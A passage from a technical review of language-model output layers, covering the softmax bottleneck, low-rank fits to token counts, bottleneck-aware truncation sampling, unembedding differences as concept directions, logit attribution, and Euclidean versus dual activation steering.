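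The fitted table came much closer to the counts than any of the trained models did at the end of training. This includes the two largest Pythia models, even though their widths of 4,096 and 5,120 mean that their output layers allow more distributions than the table does. If the narrow output layer were the main reason these models depart from the text, a table with the same limit would depart from it about as much. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis does not hold, at least on this sample.

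The result is evidence against the hypothesis's practical claim that a width in the low thousands forces large errors. It does not determine the exact rank of the true log-probabilities, because the fit only has to make the tokens that never follow a context very unlikely. It does not have to get their relative odds right, and those odds could have any rank.

Part of the success was also predictable, since many of the sampled contexts have few plausible continuations. The median entropy of the counts is 0.24 nats, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely tokens, and the mean is 1.59 nats, or about 5 tokens. By the earlier estimate for the top m tokens, with 2,560 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000, even random unembedding vectors allow accurate probabilities for a typical set of about a hundred tokens, in any number of contexts.

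### How far the fit extends

Izzo cautions that the sample is small. The models made about 300 billion predictions during training, while the table covers about 84,000 contexts. Izzo adds that these contexts occur about 254 billion times in the text, so the gap is smaller than it seems. But rank depends on the number of distinct contexts, not on how often each one occurs, and at least 95 percent of those occurrences come from the 8,444 contexts that appear a million times or more. Nearly half of those 8,444 contexts are single tokens. Izzo leaves open whether the good fit would persist in a much larger sample.

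Most of the additional contexts would be long strings that occur once. Their counts put all the probability on one token, which a layer of this width can easily produce. A larger sample might therefore also fit well, but it would be a weak test, because a single occurrence does not show which other words could have followed.

The same issue makes the gap between the fitted table and the models overstate how much better a model of this width could predict new text. Each context in the table has its own vector, so the fit can reproduce accidents of the text, such as the one word that happened to follow a rare sentence, which a good language model should not do. One sampled context, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurs once in the text, and the 12-billion-parameter model had a distance of 1.00 from the single recorded continuation. Among the tenth of contexts where that model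 was furthest from the counts, the median context occurred twice.

### Frequent contexts that the models still miss

The largest models also predict badly in some contexts that occur more than 10,000 times, often enough for reliable counts, so rare contexts do not account for all the disagreement. These are mostly short contexts with many plausible continuations. Among the frequent contexts, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counts and the 12-billion-parameter model's distance from the counts was 0.81. For example, one fragment of Java code that declares a text field occurs 14,151 times and is followed by the field's name, which could be almost anything. The counts have an entropy of 5.74 nats, equivalent to about 310 equally likely tokens, while the model's prediction has an entropy of 6.91 nats, or about 1,000 tokens. The distance between the counts and the prediction is 0.79.

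A narrow output layer could produce this pattern, since a distribution over several hundred tokens is harder to match than one over five. Izzo gives the fitted table's error only for the whole sample, so it is unclear how well a table of rank 2,560 fits these contexts. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, however, the model came closer to the counts for longer inputs, with a correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. A limit in the output layer would not obviously explain this, because the model uses the same unembedding vectors for short and long contexts. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets the transformer compute a wider range of distributions, which would mean that the difficulty arises in the transformer blocks.

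Izzo also found that the Pythia models matched string counts from the whole text better than counts of only the strings that start a training window, even though the models predict from the beginning of each window during training. Shifting the starting point by 1 or 1,024 tokens made almost no difference.

Randomness in training matters more, especially for small models. Izzo compared Pythia models trained from different random starting weights and with the text in a different order. On average, two runs of the 70-million-parameter model differed more from each other than from the counts. In the larger models tested, the gap between runs was smaller than the gap to the counts, so chance explains less of their error.

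The 70-million-parameter model's error on individual contexts also fluctuated far more during training than the 12-billion-parameter model's. Izzo connects this to 2026 work by Jing Huang and others, who found that the gradients of different examples interfere with each other more in small models. This interference might instead explain the late loss of performance that Godey and colleagues attributed to the output layer, but nobody has tested the two explanations against each other on the same checkpoints.

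Two further problems limit Izzo's conclusions. Pythia's developers set the starting weights of the two largest models incorrectly, which may have made them train worse. All the models are also far smaller than the leading ones in 2026.

### Errors on unlikely tokens

A bottleneck could raise the average loss only slightly and still put small amounts of probability on the wrong tokens. This matters when generating text, because a model samples hundreds of tokens and a single absurd one can spoil the result. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* argues that the softmax bottleneck causes some of these errors and that the usual remedy hides them.

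The remedy is to discard tokens below a probability threshold. The paper proves that this works if the model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than δ. Each token then gets at least e^(−δ) times its true probability, so the total shortfall over all tokens is at most 1 − e^(−δ). The predicted and true probabilities each sum to one, so the total surplus equals the total shortfall, and no single token's surplus can exceed 1 − e^(−δ). Any token with a predicted probability above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore has a true probability above zero.

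The guarantee depends on an assumption that real models do not meet. With a threshold of 0.0009, one of the values that worked best for GPT-2, the model could not underestimate any token's true probability by more than about 0.1 percent. The proof explains why a threshold can work in principle, but it does not show that commonly used thresholds remove only impossible tokens.

A threshold also treats all tokens alike, whereas errors from the bottleneck depend on the unembedding vectors. If the model's hidden state minimises the loss, the true distribution has the same mean unembedding vector as the predicted one. The paper's sampling method, basis-aware threshold sampling, combines this condition with the threshold. When the program draws a token, it looks for a possible true distribution that meets three requirements:

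- The drawn token has probability zero.
- The mean unembedding vector equals the model's.
- No token's probability exceeds the model's by more than a factor of e^δ.

If such a distribution exists, the token might be impossible, so the sampler rejects it and draws again. Otherwise it keeps the token. The requirements are all linear, so a linear program can check whether such a distribution exists.

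In the four-token model at h = (1, 0.5), a plain threshold of 5 percent discards "woman", but the new method keeps it. A distribution with the same mean vector as the model's and zero probability for "woman" would have to give "man" 11.9 percent, which is 37 percent more than the model's 8.7 percent. Under the new method, a 5 percent threshold allows an excess of only 5.3 percent.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the method can also reject a token and keep a less likely one. After the single word "Taylor", the model gives "Swift" a probability of 43 percent, the fragment "Sw" 0.22 percent, and "Hanson" 0.17 percent. A plain threshold that adapts to the spread of the distribution kept "Sw" and dropped "Hanson", while the new method did the reverse. The paper suggests that "Sw" gets its probability because its unembedding vector is close to that of "Swift".

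Solving the full linear programme was too slow for generating text. Of the solvers the team tried, only one commercial product could do it in under a minute. Replacing the output matrix with about 20 of its most important directions cut the time to about a second. This drops some of the programme's conditions, which makes a suitable distribution easier to find, so the shortcut rejects every token the full programme would and possibly others. Most sampled tokens are likely enough to need no check, and the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token.

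The team tested the method on 5,000 openings from web pages. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text, where higher is better. To keep the comparison fair, they set each pair of methods to reject the same share of tokens in human writing. With strict settings, close to always choosing the most likely token, the new method scored higher at every size:

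| GPT-2 model | Adaptive threshold | Same threshold type with the output-matrix condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

The gains of 1.8 to 2.8 points matter less because no method won at all four sizes once each used its own best setting. Human judges preferred the new method by 43 percent to 38 percent in one comparison, with the rest ties, and by 48 percent to 47 percent in a stricter one.

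The best evidence that the unembedding geometry matters is that, in GPT-2 XL, using more directions in the linear programme gave a higher MAUVE score. The paper calls this direct evidence that correcting for the softmax bottleneck reduces errors, but some of the errors may have a cause other than the bottleneck. Tokens whose vectors resemble that of a very likely token may receive too much probability because training did not separate them enough, even where the layer could have. The condition on the mean vector would catch some of those errors too. Chang and McCallum's fine-tuned GPT-2, which did much worse than its own vectors seemed to allow, shows that such failures occur. These failures also weaken the method's premise that every hidden state minimises the loss.

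The paper proposes that low-rank output layers have caused little visible trouble because text generators almost always discard unlikely tokens. It shows that the log-probabilities of GPT-2 XL reach a rank of 1,600, the model's width, and stop there, while the rank after truncation keeps rising with the number of contexts. But setting the probabilities of a different group of tokens to zero in each context will raise the rank of almost any table, whether or not those are the right tokens to remove. Truncation also can't explain why replacement output layers brought only modest perplexity gains in transformers, because perplexity is measured without it.

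### Low rank over several tokens

The rank limit applies to predicting one token, but Golowich and colleagues built tables of logits that cover longer continuations. Each table has one row per prompt and a group of columns per continuation. Each entry is the centred logit of a possible next token after the prompt followed by the continuation. The main tables used about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

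The width d of the output layer does not force such a table to have low rank. For a single continuation, the logits of all prompts lie in a space of at most d dimensions. A different continuation leads to different hidden states, so each one can add its own dimensions, and the limit on the rank grows with the number of continuations. In OLMo-7b, the limit does not constrain even the columns for a single continuation, because there are only 50 of them and d is 4,096.

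The singular values of these tables nevertheless fell steadily, with the value at position i roughly proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 for most other tables, including those from Mamba-1.4b, which has no attention layers. When α is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays bounded as the table grows, so some fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error. If α is below 0.5, the rank needed for an accurate approximation grows in proportion to the table.

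An exponent so close to the line makes the fixed rank very large. If α were exactly 0.536 and the pattern continued forever, leaving out no more than 10 percent of the sum of squares would take a rank of about 40 trillion. In a table with 10,000 rows, a rank of 500 would leave out about 24 percent. (Both figures exclude the largest singular value, as the fit does.) The steady fall in Kullback-Leibler divergence mentioned earlier is more informative because it compares the predicted distributions directly. "Approximately low rank" here means that the error falls in a regular way as the rank rises, not that a few hundred dimensions capture everything.

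Training creates this structure. Before training, OLMo-1b had the same architecture and width, but its α was about 0.374, below the dividing line. The divergence from a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value.

The tables do not show whether the structure comes from language or from the way networks compress a prompt. The prompts were short, between 50 and 200 characters, and after a continuation of similar length the prompt may affect the next token in only a limited number of ways. Models with and without attention gave similar results, which is consistent with the structure coming from language, but all of them learned by predicting the next token with a narrow output layer. Checking the text directly, as Izzo did for single tokens, would be much harder because a prompt followed by a particular continuation rarely occurs more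 than once, which leaves no useful counts to compare with the models.

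## Measurements of unembedding differences as concept directions in trained models

The log-odds of two tokens are linear in the hidden state whatever a model has learned, so only measurement can show whether a trained model gives a concept a single direction. In the main tests, the unembedding differences of word pairs for the same concept point in more similar directions than those of random pairs, but they are far from parallel.

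### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested their definition on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, which has a width of 4,096. They chose 27 concepts, covering grammar (accept and accepts, album and albums), meaning (actor and actress, Austria and Vienna), capital letters, translation between two languages, and common words against rarer synonyms. Most word pairs came from a published set of analogies, and ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for eight concepts. Both words had to be single tokens, which left 641 pairs, including 63 for singular and plural, 11 for male and female, and only 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

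The researchers took the average of a concept's unembedding differences as its direction. Because each pair shifts the average towards its own difference, they left that pair out of the average before projecting its difference onto it. For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction. They measured these projections with their own inner product, which uses the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary.

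For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences between held-out pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats. The histograms of projections show that the held-out differences share a component, but not how much of each difference that component makes up.

Random pairs are also a weak baseline. The average difference for a concept is the average of the second words minus the average of the first words, so it does not depend on how the words are paired. In the relation between things and colours, for example, swapping the colours of "ant" and another thing would leave the average unchanged. Some of the alignment may therefore reflect the gap between the two groups of words rather than the relation within each pair. Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs from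 the same concept would separate the two effects. The gap between groups might also explain the exception, since colours form a compact group of words and parts of things do not.

Park, Choe and Veitch also projected hidden states onto the directions. The French⇒Spanish direction separated 218 French passages from 214 Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. A model can pass this test even if the differences between paired words are not parallel. LLaMA-2's output layer has no bias, so projecting a hidden state onto the average difference gives the average log-odds of the Spanish words over their French translations, up to a scale factor. Any model that gives Spanish words higher probability after Spanish text should therefore pass.

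### Simulated concepts and real sentences

The simulations of Jiang and colleagues gave nearly parallel differences when the model saw every combination of concepts. They repeated them under less favourable conditions and also measured whether the hidden states of contexts differ along the same directions as the tokens. The table gives average cosine similarities:

| Setting | Between unembedding differences | Between hidden-state differences | Between the two kinds |
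|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, ordinary gradient descent | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, Adam optimiser | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 kinds of context | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

Kinds of context here differ in which concepts they settle, so ten concepts allow 1,024 kinds. Training on about 5 percent of them did little harm. Leaving out combinations of concepts, as real vocabularies do, hurt the hidden states much more than the unembedding vectors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training was too short for problems of this size, or that the missing combinations add zero probabilities that misalign the vectors.

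They also made the layer narrower than the number of concepts, and alignment fell only slightly. But a narrower layer has less room for separate directions, so this result doesn't address the concern that a small width forces the differences together. A layer much wider than the number of concepts would be a better test.

In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the directions of the same 27 concepts with hidden states from real text. For each of four language pairs, they took 150 random samples of translated book passages, keeping only those of 20 to 150 tokens. The average hidden-state difference between French and Spanish passages had the highest absolute cosine similarity with the directions for French⇒Spanish and related language concepts. Absolute cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between directions that point the same way and directions that point opposite ways.

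The second comparison used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ by a word or two and require some knowledge of the world to interpret. In one pair, a delivery truck zoomed by a school bus because "it was going so fast" or "so slow". Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the two sentences' context embeddings with the unembedding difference of the words that changed. Matching pairs had an average cosine of 0.042 and a maximum of 0.161, against 0.011 and 0.081 for pairs that did not match. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so matching pairs scored above chance, but 0.042 is still an angle of nearly 88 degrees. The best matches with the 27 concepts reached about 0.31, for example between male⇒female and a pair of sentences ending in "charming woman" and "charming baby".

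Jiang and colleagues say that the partial alignment strongly validates their theory. The theory correctly predicts which directions are closest, but the simulated directions were nearly parallel, and a theory that allows alignments anywhere from 0.04 to 1 is hard to refute. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract concept need not lie along a single direction.

### The logit difference as a measure

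Researchers also use unembedding differences without claiming that they represent concepts. To study how a model does a task, they record the logit of a right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. This logit difference equals the log-odds between the two answers if the output layer is linear, and the logits of other tokens do not affect it. Researchers commonly compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one that calls for the other answer, then change parts of the model to find which ones affect the logit difference.

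Ignoring the other tokens is sometimes a drawback. In the four-token model, the hidden states (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) both give king a logit difference of 1 over queen. In the first case king has 64.4 percent and queen 23.7 percent, while in the second they have 8.7 and 3.2 percent because "man" and "woman" take most of the probability. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of how to find the parts of a model that carry out a task, therefore also reports the probability difference:

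PD = p(clean answer) − p(corrupted answer)

This lies between −1 and 1. In the example, it is 0.41 for the first hidden state and 0.055 for the second. The reported effect is the PD on the clean prompt minus the PD on the corrupted one.

Some tasks have many right answers. If a text says that a war began in 1732 and ended in 17__, any two digits above 32 are possible. *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all endings above 32 and subtracts those of the endings at or below it. It uses the same approach for subject-verb agreement. A measurement from a single pair of tokens would depend on which two endings the researcher chose.

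### Splitting a logit difference among the parts of a model

Each attention layer and feedforward layer adds its output to a running vector, so the vector that reaches the final normalisation is the sum of the input vector and all these outputs. Direct logit attribution uses the linearity of the inner product to split a logit difference into one contribution from each term in this sum.

Suppose that in the four-token model the hidden state (1, 0.5) is the sum of four vectors, and leave normalisation aside for now. An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer:

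| Part | Vector added | King over queen | King over man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Attention head A | (0.3, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Attention head B | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Feedforward layer | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

King minus queen is (0, 2), so each number in the third column is twice the second entry of the vector. Head A raises the logit of king relative to queen, and head B lowers it. Both heads raise the logit of king relative to man, so whether a part of the model helps or hinders depends on the wrong answer chosen for comparison.

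Attributing one token's logit is less well defined. Head A adds 1.1 to king's logit, but subtracting (1, 0) from every unembedding vector changes this to 0.8 without changing any prediction. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) handles this ambiguity for classifiers in general by subtracting the mean contribution to all classes. In the example, the mean is 0.3 with the original vectors and 0 with the shifted ones, so the result is 0.8 either way.

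Researchers could attribute the probability instead, but the softmax flattens out near certainty. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a sigmoid of the sum of two inputs. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the output is almost 1, and the first input's attribution is the whole rise of 0.5 from the baseline. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so they share the same 0.5, and the first input's attribution halves although its value doubled.

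In a well-known 2022 study, Kevin Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and measured the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. They found heads, which they called name movers, that attend to a name and write a vector that raises its logit. Negative name movers, like head B in the table, write a vector that lowers it. When the team disabled the name movers, backup heads made up for much of the loss, so a component's direct contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it.

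*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces a token's logit back through the network because the gradient of the softmax vanishes when the model is confident. Starting from the logit makes the method miss suppressive components such as the negative name movers, which is a reason for caution about methods that start from a logit. Splitting the logit difference directly includes these components as negative terms.

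With normalisation, a part's contribution to the log-odds only approximates the effect of removing that part. Suppose the model divides the sum by its root mean square, which is 0.791 for (1, 0.5). The log-odds of king over queen become 1.26. Researchers usually keep this divisor fixed and divide every contribution by it, which makes head B's contribution −0.76. Without head B, the sum would be (0.9, 0.8), its root mean square 0.851 and the log-odds 1.88, so removing the head raises the log-odds by 0.61, not 0.76. The contributions with a fixed divisor add up exactly to the actual log-odds, so checking their sum does not reveal this error. The error is small when the part hardly changes the length of the vector and larger when it supplies much of that length.

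### Steering towards "queen"

Park, Choe and Veitch tested steering on 15 sentence beginnings written by ChatGPT-4, such as "Long live the", for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". They multiplied the male⇒female direction by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors and added the result to the last hidden state at strengths up to 0.4. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed roughly constant. The second result is more informative, because adding any vector that has a positive inner product with the queen-minus-king unembedding difference raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king".

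The effect on the whole distribution was less consistent. After "Long live the", the five most likely tokens at the highest strength were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" came first and "queen" second. At half that strength, the top token for this prompt was "her", which had been fourth without steering. Since it follows "a", it is probably the beginning of "hereditary". The pronoun and the fragment share a vector, so steering towards female words also promotes a word unrelated to gender.

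### Dual steering

Park, Nief and colleagues developed a method that aims to limit such side effects. The usual method adds a probe's direction β to the hidden state. They call this Euclidean steering, and argue that it mixes up two kinds of vector, because β measures hidden states and need not be a good direction in which to move them. Their alternative, dual steering, adds β to the mean unembedding vector μ and finds the hidden state that produces the new mean:

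μ(new h) = μ(h) + tβ

They prove that if one of the hidden states that give the probe a chosen reading minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original prediction, it satisfies this equation. That hidden state also changes the distribution over everything except the concept as little as possible, provided that the concept splits the probability of every word pair in the same proportion and that words outside the pairs do not depend on the concept.

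The four-token model with the extra word "heir" (0, −3) meets this assumption. Start at (1, 0.5) and steer with β = (0, −1) until female words have 73 percent of the probability within the pairs. Euclidean steering reaches this point at (1, −0.5), and dual steering at (1.5, −0.5):

| Token | Before | Euclidean steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 63.6% | 19.2% | 23.4% |
| queen | 23.4% | 52.1% | 63.6% |
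| man | 8.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| woman | 3.2% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| heir | 1.2% | 19.2% | 8.6% |

Dual steering keeps the combined share of "king" and "queen" at 87 percent because μ moves only along the gender coordinate. "Heir" still gains, though less than half as much. "Man" and "woman" together fall from 11.8 to 4.3 percent. These side effects occur because no hidden state in two dimensions can hold everything else fixed.

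In a real model the calculation takes many small steps, each of which solves a linear system with the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current probabilities. The vector that Park, Choe and Veitch add also uses an inverse covariance, but their covariance weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it is the same in every context. When the model is almost certain, the probability-weighted covariance is close to zero in most directions and the system may have no solution. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, the covariance covers the direction between those two but not the direction from "father" to "mother". Park, Nief and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance, which lets the first steps spread the probability over more tokens.

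They tested both methods on Gemma 3 4B with contexts from web text and concepts such as verb forms and English⇒French. They also tested them on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images, using a softmax over images. They computed each direction as the average difference in either hidden states or mean unembedding vectors between contexts with the two values of a concept. Both methods raised the probability of the target. Dual steering did better on all three measures of side effects: changes in the total probability of the word pairs, divergence of the distribution over everything else, and changes in the ranking within that distribution.

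In one example, the text was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the target was a third-person verb. Euclidean steering put much of the probability on "to" partway through, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

The advantage was not uniform. When the direction came from hidden-state differences, Euclidean steering often kept the total probability of the pairs stable and produced little divergence, though the ranking of the other words could still shift. The proof also requires a probe that reads the concept correctly for every hidden state, which Park, Nief and colleagues call a stringent requirement. A probe fitted to a finite set of texts may fail once steering produces an unusual hidden state.

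### Directions at earlier layers

All these steering tests changed the last hidden state, but researchers often add vectors in the middle of a network. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of direction across layers. The task was to make a model call a different tool, such as a search function, from a set of 15. At seven layers per model, the experiment tried four vectors of equal length on 100 pairs of tools:

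- the average difference between the hidden states for the two tools
- the difference between the unembedding vectors of the first tokens of the two names
- the unembedding vector of the target's first token alone
- a random vector

In a band of layers before the output, the hidden-state difference switched the model to the full name of the target tool more often than either unembedding direction. Near the output, the unembedding directions did so more often. This is expected if unembedding directions are exact only when followed directly by a linear map and a softmax. The run used a single random seed, so small gaps between the methods may be noise, but the crossover also appears in a separate comparison with a uniform protocol.

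Parallel differences also matter at earlier layers, where the differences are between hidden states. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the differences in the training examples had higher cosine similarity to one another, so measuring parallelism before steering could predict some failures.

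*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the similar geometry of two models' unembedding vectors to transfer a steering vector from one model to the other, even when the models have different widths. In most cases the transferred vector had an effect similar to the original's. Unembedding vectors thus help to translate directions between models, but this does not show that an unembedding difference is itself the right vector to add at an earlier layer.

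### Concepts without single-token pairs

Using single tokens also caused a problem in the tool experiment. Four of the tools have names that begin with "get_" and share their first token, so the unembedding difference between any two of them is zero. The experiment left out the 7 of 100 pairs affected by this when it tested unembedding differences. A quarter of the concepts in LLaMA-2 had 11 or fewer usable pairs, and averages over so few differences are noisy.

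Many concepts, such as whether a word refers to an animal, have no natural opposite. There is no obvious non-animal counterpart of "dog", for example. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent such features as vectors instead of directions between two values. They represent a concept with several values as a polytope, a shape whose corners are the vectors of those values. They estimated representations for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Their method still needs words that express the concept.

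### Odds between words and belief

A high log-odds of "king" over "queen" does not mean that the model represents a person as male. Park, Choe and Veitch used 15 sentence beginnings, including "The lion is the" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first for both, although neither is about a man. It did so because the first leads into a stock phrase and the second already mentions the queen.

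The odds also leave out how likely the two words are, so Park, Nief and colleagues measure steering by a concept's probability over all its word pairs, which is less sensitive to the choice of words. This measure still describes only the next word. After "He is my", a model might give most of its probability to "friend". The odds of "father" against "mother" would then depend on the little probability that remains, although the text makes the person's gender clear.
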